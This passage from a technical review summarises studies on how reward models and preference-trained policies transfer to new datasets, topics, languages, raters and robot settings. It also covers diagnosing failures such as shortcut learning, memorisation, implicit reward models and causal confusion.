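The model trained on HelpSteer3 matches 79.3% of labels on that dataset and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, where a model trained on Anthropic Helpful matches 72.6%. Of the 18.4-point drop, 11.7 points are due to transfer and 6.7 to Anthropic Helpful's labels being harder to predict.

Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training pairs as HelpSteer3, so the extra data may account for some of the 11.7-point gap. But the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores 11.6 points lower on HelpSteer3 than one trained on HelpSteer3, despite its larger training set.

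Comparing a model's score on its original dataset with its score on a new one can be misleading, because some datasets have labels that are easier to predict. The Anthropic Helpful model scores only about one point lower on UltraFeedback than on its original dataset, but it is 5.8 points behind the model trained on UltraFeedback. Most of that gap doesn't show up in the first comparison because UltraFeedback's labels are easier to predict. The Anthropic Harmless model gains 20 points when it moves to PKU-SafeRLHF because the labels there are much easier to predict, not because its judgment has improved.

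Transfer was clearly better for harmlessness. Averaged over both model families, moving between helpfulness datasets reduced performance by 8.4 points, compared with 2.0 points for harmlessness datasets. Some moves improved performance. The model trained on RAIL's 7,862 pairs predicted the PKU-SafeRLHF labels better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, by 7.2 points with Llama and 7.3 with Qwen. A model trained in the new context is therefore a useful reference but not an upper limit, because its own training data may be poor.

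Le and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not isolate the effect of topic. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens (word fragments) and its preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels also come from different sources, with several people grading each pair in HelpSteer3 and GPT-4 supplying the judgments behind UltraFeedback. The 8.4-point drop is what developers might see if they reuse a reward model on someone else's data, but any of these differences could be responsible.

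Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model. Researchers use this setup to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They found that gains on the training dataset did not always transfer to other datasets. In one Qwen experiment, the larger model beat its small teacher by 1.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF but was 0.4 points worse on Anthropic Harmless.

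The overall results are better than that example suggests. With the simplest training method, none of the large Llama models did worse than its teacher on any unfamiliar dataset, and most did better. Changing datasets lowered performance by an average of 5.2 points even with the original labels, and using the small model's labels instead lowered it by another 1.2, so better labels from the old context would have removed only a small part of the remaining loss.

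In a further test, the large models had to pick the best of four answers in UltraFeedback. With simple weak-to-strong training, the model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best answer 45.2% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the one trained on UltraFeedback. On pairs, the same two models scored 69.6% and 76.4%.

### New topics, measured through the trained policy

Developers also want to know whether the behaviour they train in one domain is good in others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this with three changes of topic: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm. For the first two, GPT-5-nano compared each answer with a reference from the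 dataset, and the score is the share of comparisons that the trained policy won.

For summaries, the results with Llama were as follows. All the training data in this table come from Reddit.

| Training | Wins on Reddit | Wins on news |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitating example summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with a reward model | 62.6% | 58.8% |
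| Imitation, then PPO with a reward model | 44.3% | 59.7% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and here they used a reward model fitted to the Reddit comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues measure transfer by subtracting the news score from the Reddit score. The difference is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO, and they conclude that DPO specialises too much in its source domain while GRPO avoids this.

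All three methods won between 58% and 60% of comparisons on news and differed mainly on Reddit, so the news scores do not support such a strong contrast. The base model had a 29-point difference before any preference training, so most of DPO's 31.8 points cannot come from that training. With OLMo, another open model, the base difference was only 2.6 points.

The gain from preference training after imitation is a more informative measure. DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so roughly three-quarters of the gain carried over. The reward model fitted to Reddit was also useful on news, where GRPO added almost 23 points. PPO raised the news score by a similar amount but lowered the Reddit score by 15 points, a drop the researchers attribute partly to unstable training.

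There were no human comparisons of news summaries to train on, so the researchers had a larger model write new summaries and labelled these as better than the originals. A model trained with DPO on such pairs from Reddit won 62.9% of comparisons on news, while one trained on pairs from news won 78.5%. Because the same model wrote the new summaries in both sets, the 15.6-point gap is a fairly clean estimate of the benefit of training on the right topic. Training on a tenth of the news pairs reached 77.1%.

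But the win rate may overstate the quality of the policy trained on these pairs. About 10% of its summaries followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", compared with roughly 0.2% of human summaries. The larger model used the pattern about as often, and GPT-5-nano did not penalize it.

Policies trained on engineering answers seemed to lose almost nothing on cooking questions. Their scores on the two topics stayed within about eight points of each other, and the cooking score was often higher. Part of this success came from the choice of judge. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one policy explained at length how the vegetables catch the fat and prevent smoke and fires. The judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted such answers as helpful. When the researchers told it to penalise answers in the wrong professional style, the score of the policy trained with DPO on engineering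 questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of a policy trained on artificial cooking pairs rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

The judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time on a sample of 60 items per topic, about as often as people agreed with each other. So it was a reasonable substitute for the average person asked about general helpfulness, but it missed something that cooks might care about.

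For harmful requests, the score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. A Llama policy trained with GRPO on a cybercrime reward model scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the policy had learned little caution even on cybercrime. In another experiment, OLMo learned from answers individually labelled as desirable or undesirable. Its score rose from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence, which means that much of the improvement carried over to violence.

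### Preferences stated in the prompt

The best answer to a question depends on what the user asks for. One person wants the legal definition of armed robbery in a single formal sentence, and another wants it explained to teenagers. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models' scores reflect such requests. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 questions, varying qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, a language model then wrote a prompt that made that answer the most suitable of the four.

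The design holds the four answers fixed and changes only the stated preference, so that each answer is the right one in turn. If a reward model ignores the preference and always ranks the answers the same way, the right answer wins three, two, one or none of its three comparisons, depending on whether the model ranks it first, second, third or last. Any fixed ranking therefore gets six of the twelve comparisons right (50%) and picks the right answer from all four 25% of the time, which is no better than chance.

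Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best results were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% when picking one answer from four. Reward models that output a single score did best as a group, while language models trained with DPO and used as implicit reward models scored around 55% on pairs. One general language model that scored each answer separately got only 43.8%, perhaps because it often gave two answers the same score and the benchmark counts ties as errors.

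The best models clearly respond to what the user asks for, but they choose the wrong answer about half the time. Errors cluster on certain prompts. If errors were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would rank the correct answer above all three alternatives only 34% of the time, well below the 49% observed.

Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which should leave the ranking unchanged. A stable ranking can still be wrong. Reward models that output a single score combined accuracy and stability better than those that generate a written judgment.

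No human rater chose between the answers. The researchers inspected a random 20% of the data, and language models checked the rest. The benchmark therefore tests whether reward models can match an answer to a written description of a preference, not whether they can predict the preferences of a user who hasn't described them. It also has no comparison with a reward model trained on these prompts, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall in scores comes from transfer.

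### New genres and languages

Creative writing is a harder test because the preference often has no written description. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising. They first removed texts with serious errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers included a pair in the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

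Four conventional reward models agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of pairs on average. Ying and colleagues contrast this with accuracies of up to 95% on RewardBench, an established benchmark that includes safety and factual errors. They conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect objective errors.

The result fits that explanation, but the topic, the raters and the difficulty of the pairs all changed at once. Removing obvious errors leaves pairs that are closer in quality, which people also judge less consistently. Training a reward model on these annotators' other judgments would show how much of the 42-point difference is a failure of transfer. One model matched 81.8% of the English labels, so they are not random.

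The average of 52.7% also obscures differences among the four models. One was built to score mathematics, so its failure on poetry is unsurprising. Another matched 62.6% of the English pairs, far more than chance would explain in a sample of 1,200. Two of the models have identical English scores in every genre, which may be a copying error.

The 81.8% came from one of three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The other two matched 56.8% and 62.5% of the English pairs. General language models that reason at length did no better than those that do not, so reasoning alone cannot explain the best model's score. Its training data may have been more suitable, but the benchmark cannot show that.

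Scores varied sharply between genres, but some of the most striking differences rest on very few texts. On Chinese poetry, one reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%. These percentages match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and with so few pairs a score can easily be 30 points off by chance. Other differences are more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging without special training, matched 80.2% of the annotators' choices in Chinese fiction and 44.9% in Chinese promotional writing, and both scores fit samples of more than 100 pairs.

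The effect of language is harder to determine. The model with 81.8% in English scored 73.3% in Chinese, another did better in Chinese, and a third scored almost the same in both. Four annotators judged the English texts and seven others judged the Chinese. The instructors who designed the prompts also adapted them to Chinese writing traditions. Bilingual experts checked a sample to see whether the standards were consistent, but a difference in scores could still come from the raters, the genre conventions or the language.

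To isolate the effect of language, researchers could translate each pair of texts and have bilingual people judge both versions. They could then train a reward model on one language and test it on the other. To isolate the effect of culture, they could have people from different places judge identical texts in a language they share.

### New raters and physical settings

Robots constantly meet new people and can rarely ask each one for hundreds of ratings. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model can predict the impressions of someone whose data it wasn't trained on. Sixty people wearing virtual reality headsets followed a robot guide through a simulated warehouse. The robot sometimes navigated well, but at other times it spun on the spot or went the wrong way. The simulation paused regularly so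 participants could rate the robot's competence, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were, each from 1 to 5.

The researchers trained models on 59 people and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each person. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how many of a category's cases the model finds with how often its predictions of that category are correct. The average score was 0.25 for exact ratings and rose to 0.62 when the models only had to separate poor performance from acceptable or good performance.

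Predicting the direction of a judgment is easier, but the difference between the two scores overstates the improvement, because random guessing scored about 0.2 on five categories and would score roughly 0.5 on two. People also found the task difficult. Observers who saw a diagram of the movements and a rendering of the participant's face scored between 0.25 and 0.29 on exact ratings. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the ratings themselves. The models did only slightly worse on people whose ratings they had never seen than on people whose other ratings they had seen.

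The same project tested whether a model trained in simulation transfers to the real world. At Yale University, 45 passers-by followed a different robot through two indoor spaces and answered the same questions. One model learned from the virtual reality data, and another learned from passers-by other than those it was tested on. The table shows F1 scores for separating poor performance from the rest.

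| Judgment | Virtual reality, tested there | Virtual reality, tested on the real robot | Real robot, tested there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Surprise | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Clear intentions | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The score for competence fell by 0.13, with 0.05 due to transfer and 0.08 due to a harder target. Surprise showed no measurable loss. These results are encouraging, given that the robot, building and people all changed at once. However, the study collected only 235 real examples, about five per person, and scores varied so much between people that a difference of 0.05 could be chance. The model trained on real data might also have done better with more of it.

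In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried to transfer a different part of the process, the interpretation of people's reactions. They recorded the faces of people watching an agent perform a task badly, and trained a neural network to connect facial reactions with the task's rewards. The network could then rank events by reward from recorded faces, improve the agent's behaviour from live reactions, and evaluate a robot arm's movements in a new task.

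If a frown means about the same thing in both tasks, a robot could learn an unfamiliar task without anyone labelling it. The later robot guide study gives reasons for caution. Observers who saw only the participant's face predicted the ratings less accurately than those who saw where the robot and the people were moving. With only facial features, the best-performing type of model predicted competence ratings barely better than guessing. People walking through a building react to many things besides the robot, and Zhang and colleagues found that cameras on the real robot often could not see their faces.

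More recently, *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) fitted a reward model to the judgments of people who watched recordings from wheeled and legged robots. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could turn left or speed up. The researchers then tested the model by using it to steer another robot, indoors and outdoors, in places that were not in the training data. They report that the robot succeeded at least a third more often than with earlier camera-based methods, and that its paths were closer to those of human drivers.

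This shows that a reward learned from simple judgments can remain useful on new hardware. But success and similarity to a driver's path measure navigation, and bystanders did not say whether they found the movement considerate. The comparison with other methods also doesn't show how much better a reward model trained in the new surroundings would have performed.

Exact ratings can fail to transfer even when people's preferences stay the same. In Cooper and Yamagishi's listening tests, some speech systems got lower ratings when listeners heard them only alongside other good ones, so a model that predicted the original ratings perfectly would have rated those systems too high in the new test. Researchers should therefore check the model's ranking of items separately from its predicted scores. If the ranking holds, a few ratings from the new test may be enough to adjust the scale.

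### Which changes cost most

Among the tests of reward models that include one trained in the new context, moving between helpfulness datasets caused the largest loss of accuracy, averaging 8.4 points and reaching 13.9 from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3 with Qwen. For trained policies, using artificial pairs from Reddit instead of news lowered the win rate by 15.6 points, which is not directly comparable with a loss of accuracy on labels. Models trained on harmlessness transferred better, perhaps because people in different projects agree more about which answer is dangerous than about which is helpful. Moving from virtual reality to a real robot caused little loss, although that estimate is the least precise.

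Reward models had some of their lowest accuracies on creative writing, which may be the change of context that reduces accuracy the most. For now, a low score on it could reflect poor transfer, inconsistent annotators or both. Stated preferences pose the same problem, though the best reward models do much better than chance on them.

There is least evidence about what happens when only one part of the context changes. Most of these experiments change the prompts, the raters and the source of the answers together, because researchers build them from existing datasets. Few include repeated judgments of the same items, which would show how predictable the new labels are. Robot studies more often control the setting and test the model on people whose data was left out of training, but their samples are small.

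Developers who want to reuse a reward model can begin by collecting a few hundred labels from the new context. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five points, small enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 74% to 61%. They then need more labels to train a model in the new context and learn how much of the fall is due to transfer. If transfer explains most of the fall, the likely causes include shortcuts, such as relying on a preference for length that held only in the original data.

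## Finding why a reward model fails to transfer, and repairing it

A transfer test shows how much accuracy a reward model loses in a new context, but not why. The model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with preferred behaviour in the training data but isn't the reason raters preferred it. Its score may depend too much on particular words. Its input may leave out the circumstances that decided the rater's choice. Or the training data may have been so uniform that several reward functions fit it equally well. Collecting more labels of the same kind usually does little to fix any of these problems, so developers need to identify the cause.

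### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

A reward model can predict a training label by applying a general pattern or by memorising that particular pair of answers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same kind of model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. For every pair, they calculated

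counterfactual memorisation = TM − TG.

TM is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the rater's choice, TG is the same average for models not trained on it, and memorisation is TM minus TG. Suppose TM is 0.95. If TG is 0.93, memorisation is 0.02, and general patterns learned from other pairs predict the label almost as well as training on the pair itself. If TG is 0.40, memorisation is 0.55, and a model that had not seen the pair would lean towards the response the rater rejected.

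Heavily memorised pairs are exceptions to the patterns the model has learned, so they help to reveal those patterns. Not all of them are evidence of shortcuts, because the model also has to memorise careless labels and sincere minority preferences, which are hard to predict from other data.

Verhoeven and colleagues used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM, where users rated answers from 21 chatbots, and 137,000 English pairs from Community Alignment, where one chatbot wrote all the answers. They described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request, and added what the datasets record about users and chatbots. They trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation score from these features. It explained 39% of the variation in scores in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise,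 since each score comes from only five models.

When a PRISM user rated the winner far above the loser, models trained on that pair gave the user's choice a high probability. For models that had not seen the pair, the size of the rating gap hardly mattered except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good model would do the opposite, recognising clear cases by general rules and memorising only the subtle ones. The Bradley-Terry loss may explain this, since a model can keep reducing it by widening the reward gap on pairs it already ranks correctly.

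However, the loss for PRISM also included a term for preference strength. The paper quotes an earlier finding by Llama 2's developers that such a term helps on clear pairs and hurts on similar ones, so it may have caused part of the effect. The same pattern appeared with Community Alignment, whose loss had no such term. But there the researchers had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several users had answered, and users received a ready-made prompt only about 2% of the time.

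In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward model was given only the text, but chatbots have recognisable styles, and the model gave higher scores to answers from chatbots that users generally liked. When a less popular chatbot wrote the better answer, models that had not been trained on the pair did much worse than models that had. This shortcut is especially unreliable when the reward model is used to train a policy, because the policy develops a style that none of the 21 chatbots had.

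In Community Alignment, the models were poor at predicting the choices of new users with no more than a secondary education. The models had no information about education, and the researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed. But almost all of these users came from a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated people, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a trace of how the data were collected. Another possible explanation is that these users differ more from one another or answer less consistently, either of which would make a new person's choices hard to predict. Repeating questions would help distinguish these explanations.

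The findings on length and compliance best match what developers see in practice. On unseen pairs, the models favoured longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked. They had to memorise the cases in which a shorter answer or a refusal won. In PRISM, length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on predictions for unseen pairs as for seen ones. In the most heavily memorised pairs, the winning answer was often brief, sometimes a single word. In a new context every pair is unseen, so the memorised exceptions no longer help and the preference for length remains.

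These reward models were built on a small language model with one billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs. The memorisation values correlated strongly with the earlier ones, and almost the same features mattered most, but this is weak evidence about models with tens of billions of parameters. The researchers also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one pass and then fell, from 65% to 63% in PRISM and from 72% to 69% in Community Alignment. A developer who stops training when held-out accuracy is highest should see less memorisation.

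Few developers have the compute for 25 training runs, but two less demanding checks can help find the same faults. Developers can hold out every answer from one chatbot, or every user from one round of recruitment. They can also calculate accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which the shorter one did. If the longer answer wins two-thirds of the time, a model could score 72% overall while matching 85% of the labels that favor the longer answer and only 46% of the others.

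### Training against surface edits

Developers can also test for a shortcut by changing only the surface of an answer and seeing whether its score moves. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, build this test into training. Their program takes the winning answer and applies fixed rules that neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases. It then measures how far each edit changes the winner's lead over the losing answer:

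sensitivity = average change in the lead + penalty × share of edits that reverse the preference

weight = 1 − sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1

Suppose the winner leads by 1.2, and two edits change the lead to 1.1 and 0.9. The average change is 0.2, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. On another pair, the lead is 0.8, and the edits change it to 0.2 and −0.2. The average change is 0.8 and one edit reversed the preference, so the weight is below 0.2. The program multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by its weight and does not add the edited answers as training examples. Pairs in which a plain answer won tend to keep their full weight because they have few surface features to remove, so these exceptions gain influence.

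The program has to recalculate the weights as the model changes. When Liu and colleagues set the weights before training and kept them constant, accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark fell from 69.0% to 66.4%, because the untrained model had not yet developed the shortcuts that the weights were supposed to detect. Updating the weights continuously raised accuracy to 73.1%.

The table compares ordinary training with DynaCF for two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, both trained on HelpSteer3.

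| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more impressive style. With DynaCF, the smaller model went from choosing the worse answer in most of these pairs to doing no better than guessing. DynaCF weakened the model's reliance on style but did not teach it to recognise the better answer. The larger model gained less on every measure except easy pairs, where neither model changed much.

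When the target is undefined, it is hard to decide which features are superficial. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that length and format were the most common causes of disagreement in chatbot preferences. Removing a list makes an answer worse for someone who wants one, so a reward model trained to ignore such edits would miss part of what that person values. Developers can check whether edits affect quality by asking raters to compare some answers with their edited versions. If the raters see no difference in quality but the score changes a lot, the reward model is at fault. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may sometimes remove useful information. They also edit only the winning answers, although losing answers can contain misleading surface features too.

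### Two ways to read a score from a language model

The same language model, trained on the same comparisons with the same loss, can produce a score in two ways. Internally, it represents a prompt and an answer as a long list of numbers, which captures much of their meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. An implicit reward model, the kind that DPO produces, uses the probability of the answer:

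score = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model),

where β is a fixed number. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, its score is 0.69β.

Implicit reward models usually rank new answers less accurately than explicit ones. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to their dependence on particular words. An implicit reward model scores an answer using its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. At each position, the probabilities of all possible words add up to 1. If the preferred answer in a training pair begins with "Yes", training therefore makes "Yes" more likely and other openings, such as "Certainly", less likely. This can lower the score of an answer that means the same thing but uses different words.

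In an explicit model, a new answer's score rises if its internal representation is more like the winner's than the loser's, whatever words it uses. Razin and colleagues prove that explicit and implicit models differ for one-word answers, assuming that training leaves the representations unchanged. On words absent from the training data, the implicit model does no better than guessing, while the explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

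They then tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and the agreeing answers were always the winners. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore reversed the ranking of nearly all the paraphrases.

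The contrast was smaller on realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | The same test answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
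| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The ranking reverses when models trained on chat judge mathematics and code, where implicit reward models are about ten points better. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Mathematics and code have correct answers, so this result helps little in choosing a model for another undefined target, such as condolence letters. When models are trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, both kinds perform close to chance.

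An older explanation for the weakness of implicit models was that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but could not produce any correct routes, so recognising good answers did not depend on being able to write them.

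To test a reward model for this problem, developers can paraphrase held-out answers and count how many rankings reverse. If many do and the model is implicit, they can train an explicit one on the same comparisons. In the chat experiment, explicit models scored about 11 points higher than implicit ones on new pairs and six points higher on reworded ones. This is only a partial repair, because the explicit models also lost almost nine points when the wording changed.

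### When the right score depends on the situation

Sometimes a reward model processes an answer correctly but lacks the information needed to judge it. The SocNav3 model received a description of the robot's task. Without it, opposite ratings of the same path for different tasks would have looked like noise, and the model would have learned a compromise that suited no task well.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. The first is the error in the predicted score difference when the model knows the right context, and the second is how much the prediction changes when the model assumes a wrong one. The total error cannot exceed their sum. Suppose answer A should lead B by 2 points for a doctor. The model predicts a lead of 1.5 when told that the user is a doctor, but without that information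 it assumes a layperson and predicts −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the answers for a doctor and 2.5 from assuming the wrong context. Training on more comparisons without context would not remove the larger part.

To teach models to use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two contexts, each favoring a different answer. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student on a nutrition course needs the essay with nutritional facts and history, while a student in a business competition needs the one about the effect on the food industry. As in Zhou and Li's test with four answers, a model that ignores the context gets half the cases right. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and in a small check people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

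The researchers then fine-tuned an existing reward model on this dataset and some general preference data. Both versions received the context in these tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Their own data, with short criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Their own data, with described scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| RewardBench, with added contexts | 83.3% | 87.1% |
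| Chatbot Arena, context guessed from the prompt and answers | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context inferred with knowledge of the person's choice | 85.9% | 90.9% |

The last two rows use the choices of real chatbot users. When GPT-4 had to guess the context, the fine-tuned model did no better than the original. It did better only when GPT-4 was shown which answer the person preferred before writing the context, and such a context can reveal the label. The training therefore helps a model use a good context but does not provide one. Developers should record the relevant circumstances when they collect the judgments, because guessing them afterwards is unreliable.

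A reward model can also ignore the context it receives. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate bad answers higher, which should bring agreement with the ordinary labels close to zero. On Preference Bench, the original model still agreed with 50.5% of those labels, and the fine-tuned model with 29.3%. Reversing the instruction this way is a quick check, since a model that hardly changes its ranking is not using the context much.

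### Learning what the context changes

In robotics, a change of context often alters how much something matters without changing the person's priorities. Someone who puts safety before speed wants a robot arm to keep away from a hot stove but doesn't care how close it gets to a cold one. A standard reward model has to learn both the preference for safety and the effect of the stove's heat from the same comparisons.

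Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, learn a person's priorities separately from how the situation affects each feature. They start with features people can understand, such as the distance to the stove on a scale from 0 to 1. For each feature, a small neural network learns a version adjusted for the situation. When the stove is off, the adjusted distance should be the same everywhere, and when it is hot, the value should rise as the arm moves away. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted features, and the weights express the person's priorities. If the priorities change, the robot can keep the adjusted features and learn only new weights.

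To train the adjustment, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the two are equal, for example when the stove is cold and the distance doesn't matter. If the person compared the situations as a whole, the robot couldn't tell whether the answer was based on the stove, the laptop or the cup.

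Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared this method with learning a shared representation from ordinary preferences. They used three simulated kitchen tasks, with programs in place of people and the same number of preliminary questions for both methods. When each method had only five to ten further comparisons to learn a new set of priorities, theirs was up to 15% more accurate. They also report reaching the same accuracy with a tenth of the comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a task instead of one. Some of the adjustments still wrongly treated a feature as relevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty.

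Twelve people then taught the robot how the sharpness of a utensil and the heat of a stove should affect its distance from people and from the stove. Even after 25 questions, they rated the adjusted features as closer to their preferences than the unadjusted ones. The ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. For the distance from people, six participants wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five different variations. An adjustment learned from one group may therefore need correcting for the next user.

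### Carrying an intention over to new objects

Unfamiliar objects cause a related problem. A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class has no learned score for modelling clay. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward and describes the new scene in terms that reward already covers. A language model infers the person's likely intention, such as "pack art supplies", by comparing the demonstration with what a standard controller would have done. It then classifies each new object by whether it serves that intention. If it does, the robot scores it like the matching object from training, and if not, like a distractor. Clay is therefore scored like a paintbrush, even though a dish scrubber looks more like one and the word "toothbrush" is closer to "paintbrush".

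Amin and colleagues report that this method outperformed matching by appearance or wording on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, and that it also worked on a physical robot arm. Their reward comes from demonstrations, but they note that the method does not depend on how the robot learned the reward, so it should also work with one fitted to comparisons. The main risk is getting the intention wrong. Someone who packs a paintbrush may want art supplies in general or only painting supplies, and clay belongs in the bag only in the first case. The intention is a short sentence, so the user can read and correct it before the robot acts, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

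### Inferring a person's preferences from a few examples

If nobody has described what a user wants, a model may be able to infer it from the user's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 invent five users and choose answers for them. With no information about the user, their fine-tuned reward model matched 52.8% of the choices. It matched 63.7% when given a profile that GPT-4 had inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% when the profile was inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% when given the true profile. Real people would probably have to answer more questions, because they contradict themselves more often than GPT-4 does and because GPT-4 was inferring the profiles from choices it had made itself.

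Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a person's earlier comparisons instead of a written profile. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, receives these comparisons as part of its input and predicts the next one without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer version cannot predict correctly for everyone, even with unlimited examples.

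An example with one feature shows why. Suppose one answer in each pair is one unit more formal than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who gives formality a weight of 1 picks the formal answer 73% of the time, and a person with a weight of 4 picks it 98% of the time. If a formal choice counts as +1 and an informal one as −1, their averages are 0.46 and 0.96. Recovering the weights requires multiplying the first average by 2.2 and the second by 4.1, but the one-layer version has to use the same multiplier for everyone. Here it still favours the right answer and gets only the strength of the preference wrong. With several features, the distortion can also change which answer it favours.

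Sun and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of two-way choices, which goes further than their proof. The limit belongs to the simple transformer, since 73% and 98% are different figures and ordinary logistic regression could recover both weights from enough choices. Their remedy is still useful when examples are few. They add the time a person takes to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and report substantial improvements on synthetic data and on records of human decisions. With long answers, though, people spend much of that time reading, as they did when comparing image captions, so developers would have to separate reading time from hesitation.

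### When several rewards fit the same data

Even when a reward model has all the relevant information, the training data may not show which part of that information matters. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares with a coin always at the right-hand end, and raters prefer the clip that ends nearer the coin. The rules "nearer the coin" and "further right" then always pick the same clip, so a reward model could learn either one and get every held-out comparison right. If the coin moves to the left-hand end, a model that learned "further right" will get every comparison wrong.

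Causal confusion occurs when a reward model learns to reward something that merely accompanied the cause of a preference. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in simulated tasks. The reward models had very low error on test comparisons, yet policies trained with them performed badly. Training drove the policies into situations that the comparisons had not covered, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Irrelevant features, labeling mistakes and missing information made the problem worse.

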